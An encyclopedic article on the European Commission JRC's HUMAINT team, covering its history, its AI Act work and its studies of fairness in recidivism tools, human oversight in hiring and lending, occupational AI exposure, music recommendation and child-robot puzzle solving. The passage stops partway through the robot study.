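# HUMAINT: the European Commission's research project on human behaviour and AI

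## What HUMAINT is and how it came about

HUMAINT, short for "Human Behaviour and Machine Intelligence", is a European Commission research team that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people's abilities, decisions and rights. It is based in Seville at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. Emilia Gómez, an engineer and computer scientist who previously researched music, has led the team since it started in 2018. Its members have run an experiment on hiring and lending, studied children solving puzzles with a robot, and advised on the AI Act, the EU regulation on AI that entered into force on 1 August 2024.

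The team began as a three-year project with a broad question about minds and machines. It is now a permanent part of the JRC, and its stated jobs include supplying technical knowledge for EU law.

### A research service inside the Commission

The JRC dates from 1957 and began with nuclear research. Its mission today is to "support EU policies with independent evidence throughout the whole policy cycle", according to *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* by Anderberg, Asturiol and colleagues, the record of an internal workshop at the JRC's Italian site, Ispra, in May 2018. JRC staff were then using machine learning to pick out suspicious shipping containers for customs officers, gauge floods from social media posts, match tattoos in police images and guess the passwords on encrypted evidence. HUMAINT appeared among the "new initiatives". It was one of the few entries about studying what AI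 does to people, while most described building AI for a particular task.

JRC researchers work for the Commission and write mainly for its policy departments, whereas a university group mostly picks its own questions and answers to its funders and peers. This gives JRC researchers access to the people who draft laws, which few academics have. The JRC is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or order a product off the market. Its reports carry a standard notice that their scientific content does not imply a policy position of the Commission. A HUMAINT paper on the AI Act is therefore expert opinion, and no court or company has to treat it as the official reading of the law.

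The arrangement also makes influence hard to trace. The Commission employs HUMAINT's researchers, proposed the AI Act and now enforces part of it, so advice can pass between colleagues without leaving a public record. Some JRC reports also have restricted circulation, including several decryption studies cited by Anderberg and colleagues that are labelled "limited distribution".

HUMAINT was first based in the Centre for Advanced Studies (CAS) of the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The JRC set up the centre in 2016 to improve the link between science and policy, according to a JRC brochure that presents HUMAINT alongside projects on migration, economic forecasting and the digital transformation of society. CAS projects normally had an established senior scientist in charge and ran for three years at most. The centre took on subjects that might otherwise have fallen outside the JRC's day-to-day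 policy support. Under that model, HUMAINT had a fixed end date and more freedom than an ordinary JRC unit.

### The Barcelona workshop

Gómez's university in Barcelona, Universitat Pompeu Fabra, announced the project in November 2017. *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT* described a three-year interdisciplinary project on the effects of machine learning on human behaviour and social welfare, with postdoctoral posts still open. The university also held an accompanying public debate, where Vladimir Estivill spoke about ethical decisions by robots, Carlos Castillo about algorithmic bias and Xavier Serra about cultural bias in computational models.

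Gómez's field was music information research, which uses computers to analyse, search and recommend music. Many of the problems that concern AI policy had appeared early in music, where recommendation systems were already steering what people heard and software could already sing. *Assessing the impact of AI on human behaviour* (Gómez, 2022), a set of slides for a 2020 winter school, opens with Hatsune Miku, a Japanese virtual singer, and a man who had "married" her talking hologram.

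The project's first public event was a workshop at Universitat Pompeu Fabra on 5 and 6 March 2018. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*, Gómez wanted the workshop to lead to a research roadmap, a community of outside researchers, and concrete collaborations with the JRC. The guests included neuroscientists, a specialist in medical technology, several music researchers, and people from the bank BBVA's data arm, the streaming service Pandora and Telefónica.

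Each expert wrote a short position statement and named the challenges that he or she saw. Gómez edited the results as *Assessing the impact of machine intelligence on human behaviour* (2018), which closes with a list of emerging research topics. The statements fall under three themes:

- how human intelligence and machine intelligence compare;
- what algorithms may do to people's cognitive abilities and decisions;
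- what evaluation and regulation AI will need.

These correspond closely to the project's own goals, as a participant reported them in *European Commission initiatives to explore regulatory requirements for AI* (2018), a post by UnBias, a British research project on algorithmic bias. At that time, the third goal was only to identify challenges that policymakers would have to address in future.

Gómez started from the view that AI gives people cognitive assistance but also interferes by changing how they decide and what they can do unaided, so the task is to find the right balance between the two. Other people around the project doubted that the human side could be separated from the AI so easily. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, who both contributed to the workshop report, developed one such view a year later in *AI Extenders* (2019). The paper places AI tools on a continuum, from external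 systems only loosely connected to their user to processes that the user has absorbed so fully that the brain does the work and the tool becomes redundant. In between are "extenders", which work as part of a person's thinking. The paper argues that developers, policymakers and users should treat extenders as different from other ways of enhancing cognition.

At the Ispra workshop in May, Nicole Dewandre, a philosopher at the JRC, went further and argued that current approaches to AI inherit a modern picture of human beings as rational subjects, who appear either as uncompromising individuals or as mere instruments. She proposed thinking of people as "relational selves", whose lives with others are part of what they are. She held that we can recognise the political questions about AI, such as what makes a hyper-connected society fair, only if we think of people this way.

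Both arguments matter for how researchers measure the effect of an algorithm. The most convenient way is to show one person one recommendation and see whether the person's decision changes. This can show clearly that advice shifts choices, but it leaves out most of what interested Dewandre, and researchers learn little from it about someone who has worked with the same tool for years.

### From project to standing team

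By May 2018 the project's entry in the Ispra volume listed five people: Gómez, Marius Miron, Songül Tolan, Vicky Charisi and Bertin Martens. The project's scope had already grown slightly. The March announcements mentioned cognitive capabilities and decision-making, and the May entry added "socio-emotional" capabilities, probably because human-robot interaction had become one of its research areas.

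Two years later Gómez's slides listed five topics: decision-making, child-robot interaction, European labour markets, medicine, and music. Each addressed a practical policy question, such as how AI affects human decisions like the prediction of reoffending, or how social robots affect children's development. By then the project had eight associated external fellows, and its partners included Spanish universities, Cambridge and the Honda Research Institute. It had also begun to study the AI research community. With Universitat Pompeu Fabra it ran divinAI, which scores AI conferences on diversity of gender, geographical origin and the mix of academia and industry. The indicators, including the Shannon index, come from ecology, where biologists use them to measure species diversity in a habitat.

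Gómez said that combining disciplines is difficult. When disciplines work together, each may stay as it was, they may merge their perspectives, or they may fuse into something new that also draws on the knowledge of people outside research. She said the last is the hardest because fields differ in vocabulary, methods and standards of quality. One discipline can also end up only supporting another, as when engineers supply the robot for a psychologist's study.

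The project's three years ended with a report, *HUMAINT* (Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues, 2021), which named three working principles. The research is interdisciplinary, combining behavioural studies, machine learning and statistics. It is reproducible, because the team publishes its papers, datasets, code and research protocols openly. It is also collaborative, because the team works through networks and partnerships with other institutions. The 2020 slides also listed three principles, but the second was "impact", which covered policy support as well as open research. The 2021 list keeps open research but leaves out policy support. This is a little surprising for a body inside the Commission, which was about to propose a law on AI.

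HUMAINT's policy work was growing nonetheless, partly through AI Watch, the Commission service, run with the JRC, that monitors the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. *Emilia Gomez Gutiérrez*, a 2021 speaker biography from the OECD, still lists HUMAINT as a programme of the CAS but already describes it as a contributor to AI Watch. AI Watch credits HUMAINT as its partner in work on trustworthy AI, which includes testing for gender or age bias, finding ways to make systems transparent, and developing strategies for human oversight, so that people can check, override or stop a system.

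A second channel opened in 2023 with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT). ECAT, part of the JRC, gives the Commission technical support in enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, against the largest platforms and search engines. Gómez's team contributes to both that law and the AI Act as part of ECAT, according to her biography at CPDP, a yearly conference on privacy and data protection. Other JRC researchers also work under the AI Watch and ECAT names, so a publication from either is HUMAINT's only if its authors or text connect it to the team.

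The team's page on the Commission's Knowledge4Policy website, *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, last updated in March 2026, describes HUMAINT as well established at the JRC and lists four priorities: to advance the scientific understanding of machine and human intelligence, to study the social and ethical impact of algorithms, to define methods for trustworthy AI, and to contribute scientifically to EU policies on AI. The first two continue the goals of 2018. The last two show how much the project's role has changed, from identifying challenges for policymakers to helping to resolve them.

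The list of technologies has also changed, and now includes recommender systems, facial processing, conversational systems and automated driving. The team now says its purpose is to support the EU's aim of boosting the adoption of AI while putting citizens' safety and fundamental rights first. Those two aims will sometimes conflict, for instance when a study finds that a useful system treats some group unfairly.

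### The legal background

"Trustworthy AI", the phrase in HUMAINT's third priority, has a specific origin. On 9 March 2018, three days after the Barcelona workshop, the Commission published a call for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. UnBias noted the timing, and added that the Commission's advisory group on ethics had issued a statement on the same day asking for a common ethical and legal framework for AI. The expert group, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. They set out seven requirements:

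1. human oversight, so that people keep control of the system
2. safety, including resistance to errors and attacks
3. protection and careful management of personal data
4. transparency about how the system works and what it can do
5. fairness towards different groups of people
6. benefit to society and the environment
7. accountability for the system and its results

The guidelines were voluntary. HUMAINT has concentrated on three of the seven: transparency, fairness and human oversight.

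The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, turned some of these ideas into binding duties that depend on risk. The Commission usually explains the Act as a pyramid of four levels. The top level covers banned practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which are legal only if they meet requirements including data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The third covers systems with a duty of openness. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries minimal risk and almost no new duties.

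This scheme sorts systems by use, so it fits badly with models that have no single use. The final Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models can also bring "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm. Their providers must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

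The duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Commission, through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce the model rules with fines a year later. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties for high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026 for a list of uses that includes hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The new dates would be December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. Only Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can make that change, so whether the high-risk duties apply to a hiring tool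 in December 2026 depends on the amendment as well as the 2024 text.

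## Fairness and human oversight in decisions about people

One of HUMAINT's earliest studies used the records of young offenders in Catalonia to test whether a model that predicts reoffending more accurately also treats some groups worse. The answer depends partly on the definition of fairness. Computer scientists use at least 21 definitions, and some of the most common contradict each other.

### Why fairness measures conflict

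A tool that flags people as likely to reoffend can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a flag on someone who would not have reoffended, and it mainly harms that person. A false negative is a missed reoffender, and it mainly harms the public. Error-rate balance, a widely used measure of group fairness, requires each kind of mistake to be equally common across groups, such as men and women. Predictive parity requires flags to be correct equally often in every group. Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, regardless of how many of its members reoffend.

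In an invented example of the problem, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 40% of group A and 20% of group B reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 400 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
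| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 26.7% (160 of 600) | 10% (80 of 800) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than two and a half times as likely to get one. This is simple arithmetic. If *p* is a group's reoffending rate, *s* the share of reoffenders flagged and *v* the share of flags that are right, then:

share of non-reoffenders flagged = *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

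With *s* and *v* the same in both groups, only *p* can vary. A designer could close the gap by flagging fewer people in group A, but the tool would then miss more of that group's reoffenders. The problem disappears only if the tool's flags are never wrong.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that people sometimes overstate the conflict. A risk score is calibrated if, say, 30 out of every 100 people with a score of 30% go on to reoffend. A score can be calibrated in every group while the yes-or-no decisions based on it have equal error rates across groups. The two requirements become impossible to meet together when both apply to the same thing, as they do to the flags in the example.

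### Young offenders in Catalonia

*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) starts with data on all 4,753 people who finished a sentence in the Catalan juvenile justice system in 2010. All had offended between the ages of 12 and 17, and the records show who had reoffended by the end of 2015. For 855 of them, staff had completed SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. The assessor rates 24 risk factors, such as past violence or rejection by peers, as low, moderate or high, notes which of six protective factors are present, and then makes an overall judgement that is not dictated by a formula.

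Three JRC researchers and Carlos Castillo from Universitat Pompeu Fabra trained several standard machine-learning models on these 855 cases. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The sum of the SAVRY ratings reached 0.64 and the experts' overall judgement 0.66. The best model reached 0.71 using the SAVRY ratings, demographic data and criminal history, and 0.70 without the SAVRY ratings, so the laborious professional assessment added almost nothing to the prediction.

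The SAVRY sum was generally fairer than the models. Its error rates mostly stayed within the range the researchers treated as acceptable, in which one group's rate is 0.8 to 1.2 times the other's, while the models' rates often fell outside it. Under the models, foreigners who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as Spanish nationals who did not reoffend. Young people of Maghrebi (North African) origin fared worse than Spanish nationals even under the SAVRY sum.

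The main reason, as in the invented example, is that the groups reoffend at different rates. In the Catalan data, 40% of men and 20% of women reoffended, as did 46% of foreigners and 32% of Spanish nationals. Deleting sex and nationality from the data leaves much of the same information in other variables. Models that used only the SAVRY items, which include neither attribute, still produced unequal errors for Maghrebi youths.

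In *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism*, Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020) then tested two causes of bias by removing each from the training data. They added cases until the groups' reoffending rates matched, and separately used a method that rewrites the data to hide group membership. Both changes narrowed the gaps between groups, but neither reliably closed them. Matching the rates lowered accuracy by about 0.01, and hiding group membership lowered it by about 0.06. In some runs the correction went too far and women fared worse than men. Part of the improvement came from more mistakes about the group that had been better off, so Spanish nationals were wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend more often than before.

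The paper also shows that the uncorrected models used sex, nationality, age, province and criminal history most. A young person cannot change any of these by behaving better, which is a serious objection to such models in a justice system that is supposed to encourage reintegration.

The size of all these gaps is uncertain. The sample had only 108 women, and if a fifth of them reoffended, the rate at which a model misses female reoffenders depends on about 22 people. The error bars in both papers show how much results varied between repeated runs of the software, but give little indication of how they would differ in another cohort. Petersen and colleagues later trained their own model on 4,652 records from the same Catalan source and analysed only groups with at least 100 people in the test data, but still found the uncertainty in small groups so high that reliable statements about fairness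 were "near-impossible". Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending, because heavier policing of a minority raises that group's apparent reoffending rate. The explanation from unequal rates still holds despite these problems, but figures such as "almost twice" are only approximate.

The juvenile models were research exercises, but Catalan prisons have used an algorithm called RisCanvi since 2009 to support decisions on parole and prison conditions for adults. For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) collected data on 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019 and checked who returned to prison for a new crime within five years. Among people released in 2019, RisCanvi missed 84.3% of those who reoffended. Castillo is the study's only link to the earlier work, and no JRC researcher took part.

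Singh and Castillo's alternative searches among simple points-based models of nearly equal accuracy for those with the smallest gaps between groups, then gives each prisoner the lowest score that any of those models produces. It missed 31.1% of reoffenders, and the largest gap between groups on that measure fell from 15 percentage points to 5.9. Accuracy and fairness can therefore improve together, at least when the existing tool is poor. But the alternative wrongly flagged 27.8% of non-reoffenders, compared with 5.2% for RisCanvi, which rarely flags anyone.

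The effect of a score also depends on how people use it. Singh and Castillo cite reports of cases in which prison staff lowered a high RisCanvi score, giving their reasons, and prosecutors then quoted the original score to oppose release.

### The hiring and lending experiment

EU law relies heavily on people to catch the mistakes of biased tools. But people may follow a machine's advice too readily (automation bias), leaving a biased tool's mistakes uncorrected, or reject advice that is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion), so that a fair tool does little good.

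The largest HUMAINT-related study of this problem is Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The JRC's EU Policy Lab, which applies design and behavioural research to policy, ran it with HUMAINT researchers, including Vicky Charisi from the original team. The lab credits the HUMAINT researchers as colleagues from ECAT.

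In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, which stood in for performance at work. Each also received a loan of 100 experimental units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300. How much they chose to return stood in for repaying a bank.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would be in the top 30% on each task. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The fair models were right in 84.5% of cases, and the generic ones in 91.7% for lending and 91.3% for hiring. The researchers had no separate test set, so these figures may be too high. They had first tried a standard toolkit for removing bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality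 at the same time.

Here, "fair" means only that the model was not given two attributes, the remedy the Catalan studies had found insufficient. Income, for example, may still carry information about gender.

Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals made the decisions. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to work with a fair model and 477 to work with a generic one. Each professional first stated their preferences among kinds of applicant, then chose between two applicants twelve times. Those with a model saw its overall grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic had contributed to that grade. They also learned in advance whether relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

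The professionals gave the advice little weight. Even when the model clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. They followed the fair models no more than the generic ones. Most would have earned more by always following either type of model.

The advice still changed who got chosen:

- Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans, although 51% of the whole sample had said they preferred men.
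- With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the bias over nationality remained.
- With the generic model, which strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans, the preference for women turned into a preference for men, and Italians also lost out.

Personal preferences mattered about equally in all three conditions. This is mildly reassuring, because the researchers had worried that prejudiced users might treat a fair model's grades as a baseline and adjust them more precisely to their own tastes.

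Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion and not automation bias. The low rate of agreement is better evidence against automation bias than for algorithm aversion. Nobody in the experiment received the same advice from a human expert, so the results cannot separate distrust of algorithms from a general tendency to discount other people's advice. The generic model also reversed the gender preference, even though people mostly made their own choices. A small influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, can change the overall result without anyone deferring to the machine.

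### From the experiment to Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination.

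*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for one weak form of oversight, in which a professional gets a warning about the tool and is free to ignore the tool. But nobody trained the participants as overseers or told them to prevent discrimination. They earned money by picking high performers, and the generic model was good at finding them. Article 14 calls for more than a warning and the freedom to ignore the tool, so the result does not show that oversight fails when an organisation takes it seriously.

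The setting was also artificial. Adding numbers for five minutes is a poor proxy for most jobs, and participants questioned the choice and grading of the applicants' characteristics. The stakes were low, with average earnings of €6.00 in the hiring task and €4.40 in the lending task. A real recruiter has to consider a manager, a legal department and a future colleague, which could make discrimination less likely or just make the recruiter more obedient. Participants also followed the advice only weakly. In a workplace where staff accept most recommendations, a biased model would probably do more harm and a fair one more good.

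On the other hand, the study had a large sample of working professionals, random assignment, hypotheses registered in advance and real models trained on real behaviour. It is fairly strong evidence that a nominal human check can leave discrimination in place.

The follow-up interviews help explain why, though they involved only 13 volunteers. Interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They were happy to let AI analyse data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge "soft" qualities, such as how an interview went. They also wanted to know when they should override a recommendation and whether past decisions had turned out well.

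Gaudeul and colleagues also propose changes beyond the individual overseer. Organisations should set clear rules for overriding, ideally limiting it to matters that only a person can judge, and should review the overrides for bias. They should also train staff, give them feedback and monitor who gets the job or the loan. Monitoring outcomes is probably the most valuable of these, since it would catch bias from either the person or the machine. But, as with the Catalan data, an employer that hires a few dozen people a year will rarely have enough cases to tell discrimination from chance.

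Legal scholars have found related gaps in the Act. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend human oversight on three grounds: people may correct biased output, they can bear responsibility where a machine cannot, and they can show empathy for unusual circumstances. The experiment concerns only the first, so even a much worse result would not weaken the other two. But Corrêa and colleagues find that the Act only partly supports each of the three. For example, it lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole, and explanations meant to help overseers can make them rely on the system too much.

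It is harder to decide what standard the overseer should check against. A provider may build a system to satisfy one statistical measure of fairness, while EU non-discrimination law relies more on context and judges' intuition. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an overseer in hiring must follow the law rather than the provider's measure. If the two conflict, it is hard to show that automation bias caused a bad decision, because there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. The experiment avoided this problem by defining fairness as the absence of two variables.

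*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions a company can answer and document. Does more than one person oversee each case? Can overseers correct a ranking, or only accept or reject it? Does the system offer several alternatives instead of a single prediction? Do disagreements between people and the system feed into later updates? Most participants in the JRC experiment would have had to answer no to all four.

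### Oversight at work

Field evidence is more favourable to oversight. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months and 58,765 job openings. For each opening, an AI system suggested candidates, and the recruiter could look at the list or skip it and search by hand. Kaya and Bogers compared how often equally qualified men and women appeared on the resulting lists. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone, and those who looked at the AI's suggestions before searching for themselves produced the fairest lists.

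This conflicts with the JRC experiment less than it seems to. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender, whereas the professionals in Italy and Germany saw gender and nationality on every screen. Recruiters who cannot see an applicant's gender have fewer chances to act on a gender preference. Jobindex recruiters also chose when to use the suggestions, often according to how difficult a job looked, so the fairer lists may partly reflect the kinds of job involved. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the company does not know who was eventually hired.

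For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts on consumer credit in Germany, ten of them employees of lenders. The banks' systems rate applications green, yellow or red, and yellow ones go to a risk analyst who can decide largely independently. Staff can also bypass the system. One banker described approving a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. Another described a man whose severance pay would easily cover the ten months until his pension, but who was recorded in the system as having no income.

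These systems follow fixed rules and do not use machine learning, and the interviews did not measure discrimination. The interviews do suggest that handling the cases the system cannot represent is a more promising job for the overseer than glancing at every recommendation. That job carries its own risk. One adviser described colleagues refusing a customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry, the kind of override that Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to review.

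## Effects on work, musical taste and children

HUMAINT studied recruiters and loan officers experimentally, but it could not run an experiment on every job that AI could change. For employment, it instead compared occupations by the mental abilities each needs and the amount of AI research on those abilities. For music and child-robot interaction, it ran experiments again, with far fewer people than in the hiring and lending study.

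### From abilities to jobs

Cognitive abilities such as language and planning can link jobs to AI research, even when the researchers did not have those jobs in mind. Workers' tasks, such as negotiating, filling in forms and lifting patients, have little in common with AI tests such as playing Go or labelling photographs. But a clerk's e-mail and a machine-written summary both require language, and Go requires planning, as many jobs do.

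*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to rank 119 occupations. HUMAINT's Songül Tolan and Emilia Gómez wrote the paper with other JRC researchers and José Hernández-Orallo. It uses 14 abilities, including visual processing, planning, communication and navigation, from the list that Hernández-Orallo and Vold drew up for their work on AI extenders. Two abilities count as separate if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other.

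General office clerks illustrate the method. Worker surveys and O\*NET, a US database of occupations, indicate how much clerks do each of 59 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Six annotators, from a group whose disciplines ranged from sociology to computer science, marked the abilities each task requires, discussed the results and marked them again. An ability counted if at least two annotators chose it. For writing letters, memos or e-mails, all six chose "comprehension and expression" and "communication", and nobody chose any other ability. The researchers then weighted the abilities by how much clerks do each task, which gave a profile of 14 shares that add up to one.

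On the AI side, specialists marked which abilities each of 328 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) requires. The researchers then counted how often documents in AI Topics, an archive of AI news and research, mention each benchmark, which gives every ability a share of research activity. An occupation's exposure is the sum, over the 14 abilities, of

share of the ability in the occupation × share of research activity on the ability

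Using shares affects the scores of jobs that combine abilities. In an invented example, visual processing accounts for 0.12 of research activity and sensorimotor interaction (sensing and handling objects) for 0.04. Someone who screens offensive images and needs only visual processing scores 0.12. A surgeon who needs both abilities equally scores 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The surgeon's lower score reflects the idea that a machine that can only see is less useful in surgery.

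Clerks ranked at the 80th percentile, mostly because of abilities that deal with ideas, such as comprehension and searching for relevant information. The table shows some of the percentiles and how they change when the researchers assign fewer or more abilities to each task.

| Occupation | Percentile | With fewer abilities | With more abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrotechnology engineers | 100 | 98 | 94 |
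| Software developers and analysts | 98 | 99 | 88 |
| General office clerks | 80 | 86 | 66 |
| Locomotive drivers | 72 | 97 | 25 |
| Medical doctors | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 23 | 30 | 30 |
| Hotel and restaurant managers | 12 | 8 | 62 |
| Waiters and bartenders | 4 | 6 | 24 |

Exposure generally rises with wages, which was a surprise at the time because earlier waves of automation had mostly not affected doctors and teachers. The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly stable, but the positions of locomotive drivers and hotel managers depend heavily on the annotators' judgement. The ranking agrees only loosely with three earlier exposure indices, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.46.

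The counts of research activity are probably too high for some benchmarks because their names, such as "Go" and "DRIVE", are also ordinary English words. Go accounts for 17% of the hits. DRIVE, a small collection of retinal images, accounts for 5%, compared with 2.9% for ImageNet, the image-recognition test that made deep learning famous. Any such error carries over into the ability scores.

Even an accurate count would measure research effort rather than AI performance. Tolan and colleagues chose effort because a five-point gain on one benchmark can't be compared with a five-point gain on another. But researchers can work hard on a problem and make no progress. They also move on once they have solved a problem, so an ability's share of research can fall as AI becomes good at it.

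A high exposure score does not mean that AI will replace workers. If AI takes over part of a clerk's writing, the employer may need fewer clerks, or may ask the same clerks to handle more cases. The outcome depends on wages, demand and how the firm organises its work, none of which the score includes. AI could narrow the income gap if it replaces highly paid workers, or widen it if it makes them more productive. The paper describes the second effect as more likely in the short and medium term, but its data cannot show which will occur. All the effects on workers are inferred, because nobody in the study used AI.

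The scores are now mainly of historical interest because they use research activity up to 2018, before chatbots came into general use. Tolan and colleagues found almost no AI research on understanding other people's intentions, and expected AI to have little effect on abilities for dealing with people in the near future. That forecast now looks poor because chatbots tutor and advise people.

Researchers can now observe AI in use. *Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson and colleagues, identifies which work activities people already do with AI, how successfully, and across how many occupations. *Inteligencia artificial y empleo en España* (2025), a Spanish study that builds on it, reports especially high scores in computing, administration, sales and finance. The 2021 ranking also placed software developers, clerks and finance professionals high, but sales occupations varied, with marketing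 and sales professionals at the 82nd percentile and shop salespeople at the 9th.

What AI can do still differs considerably from what people use it for. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares the share of each occupation's tasks that AI can do with a measure of observed use from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. The correlation is 0.60 across all matched occupations and 0.48 among cognitive ones. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) gives examples of the mismatch among 535 tasks that its index classes as not exposed but an earlier benchmark had labelled directly exposed. One is a flight attendant's announcement of a delay, which a language model could easily write, but the data show no use of Claude for it.

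Usage data also have gaps, since one company's records leave out AI from other suppliers and do not show what happens to anyone's pay, skills or job. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) cites the 2021 paper and uses HUMAINT's central idea of connecting AI to work through abilities, but it profiles AI's capabilities instead of counting research activity.

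### Twelve weeks of electronic music

Recommendation systems influence people through repetition, so researchers can learn little about their effects from a single session. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) followed the same listeners for twelve weeks to find out whether varied recommendations make people more open to an unfamiliar genre than uniform ones do. HUMAINT partly funded the study.

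The researchers recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 from Italy, Spain and Portugal. All used Spotify and listened to music for at least an hour a day, but none was a keen listener to electronic music. For the first four weeks, the participants listened as usual. For the next four, they heard a recommended three-minute mix every weekday, with 45-second extracts from four tracks. One group heard a different electronic genre in each of its 20 sessions, while the other heard only trance. The last four weeks had no recommendations. The analysis covers the 94 people who took part regularly, 45 in the varied group and 49 in the trance group.

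After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group did so, against 9 in the trance group. The varied group also played more of the tracks it found there, even though it seemed to like the mixes slightly less. This is the study's clearest result, and it draws on behaviour as well as self-reports. However, the statistical test treats the 20 sessions as independent even though the same people took part in all of them, so it probably overstates the certainty.

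Attitudes changed less. Six times during the study, participants rated how often they would be open to listening to an hour of electronic music, from 0 (not even once a month) to 5 (every day). Openness rose slightly by the end of the listening weeks, but a month later the difference from the start was no longer statistically significant. Variety made no detectable difference, with the two groups' final scores 0.09 points apart. A test of unconscious associations, which times how fast people sort genre names with pleasant or unpleasant words, showed a small shift towards neutral, again with no effect of variety.

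The abstract nevertheless highlights "the function of diversity in increasing the openness" to electronic music, but the comparison between the groups does not support this claim. The study may also have had little chance of finding such an effect, because the median participant started at 4 out of 5. Since every participant received recommendations, the temporary rise in openness could come from taking part in a music study and answering the same questions repeatedly.

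Some changes in beliefs about the music did last. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly has acoustic instruments. Only about half disagreed after the listening weeks and again a month later, while the trance group hardly changed. The researchers tested many beliefs, so one difference could be due to chance, but this one fits what the varied group had heard. At the end, the varied group also reported a larger shift than the trance group towards seeing the genre as varied, though this relied on people's memory of their views twelve weeks earlier.

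Porcaro and colleagues measured changes in people, and the change that lasted was closer to knowledge than to taste. They had also hoped to follow everyday listening through Spotify logs, but technical faults left them with 66 accounts. The logs describe the listeners (on average they played 1,479 tracks, of which 56 were electronic) but do not show whether the recommendations changed what they played afterwards.

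### A puzzle and a robot

HUMAINT's work with children began with the question of whether a child learns more when a robot contributes at every turn or when the child decides whether to ask for help. Charisi, Gomez and colleagues (2020) tested this at a summer camp in a Spanish primary school in *Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction*.

The 20 children, aged 6 to 11, worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *d* disks takes 2<sup>*d*</sup> − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and four need 15. The puzzle is a common test of planning because the solver must often make a move that seems to lead away from the goal.

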